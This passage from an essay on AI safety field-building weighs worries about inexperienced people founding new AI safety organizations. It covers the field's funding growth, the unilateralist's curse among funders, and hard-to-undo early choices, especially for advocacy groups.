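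Wiblin and Lempel's article, which advises people to learn a field before leading risky work in it, is still available. According to a newer guide, many efficient and driven people can move into AI safety within three months. The two are compatible, since the guide is about finding work in the field, not running an organization. But a reader who follows the newer guide and then hears that funding is available for founders may never come across the older article.

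### Which worries were answered

The field's growth did more than any argument to answer the worry that one weak group could set everyone back. A group that spent $300,000 in 2017 would have made up about 3% of estimated AI safety spending that year. In 2026, when Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion, the same group would make up at most 0.03%. A newcomer is now much less likely to judge the field by that group's work.

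Hobbhahn's point about the cost of training models also addressed a real fear, at least until a group raises a lot more money. There is less reason to worry that a new group will deter a better one. Muehlhauser thinks most of the necessary work has no significant project devoted to it, and donors can now afford to fund a second group if the first does poor work.

For the people calling for more founders, the urgency of the work and the small damage they expect have mostly outweighed the worry about inexperienced founders. They have not shown that these founders make fewer serious mistakes than Wiblin and Lempel feared. Coefficient Giving has partly avoided the question by looking for experienced people.

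Arguments for new organizations now mostly leave out the unilateralist's curse, although having more funders makes it worse unless they consult each other. Critics brought it up in 2023 and again in 2025. When Cleo raised it, Kidd replied that the harm would usually be small, which does not address how often somebody will misjudge a project that could do a great deal of harm. Early choices that are hard to undo have received even less attention. Both problems are most serious for advocacy groups, which can help pass a flawed law with very little money. Hobbhahn's and Kidd's arguments also give these groups the least support.
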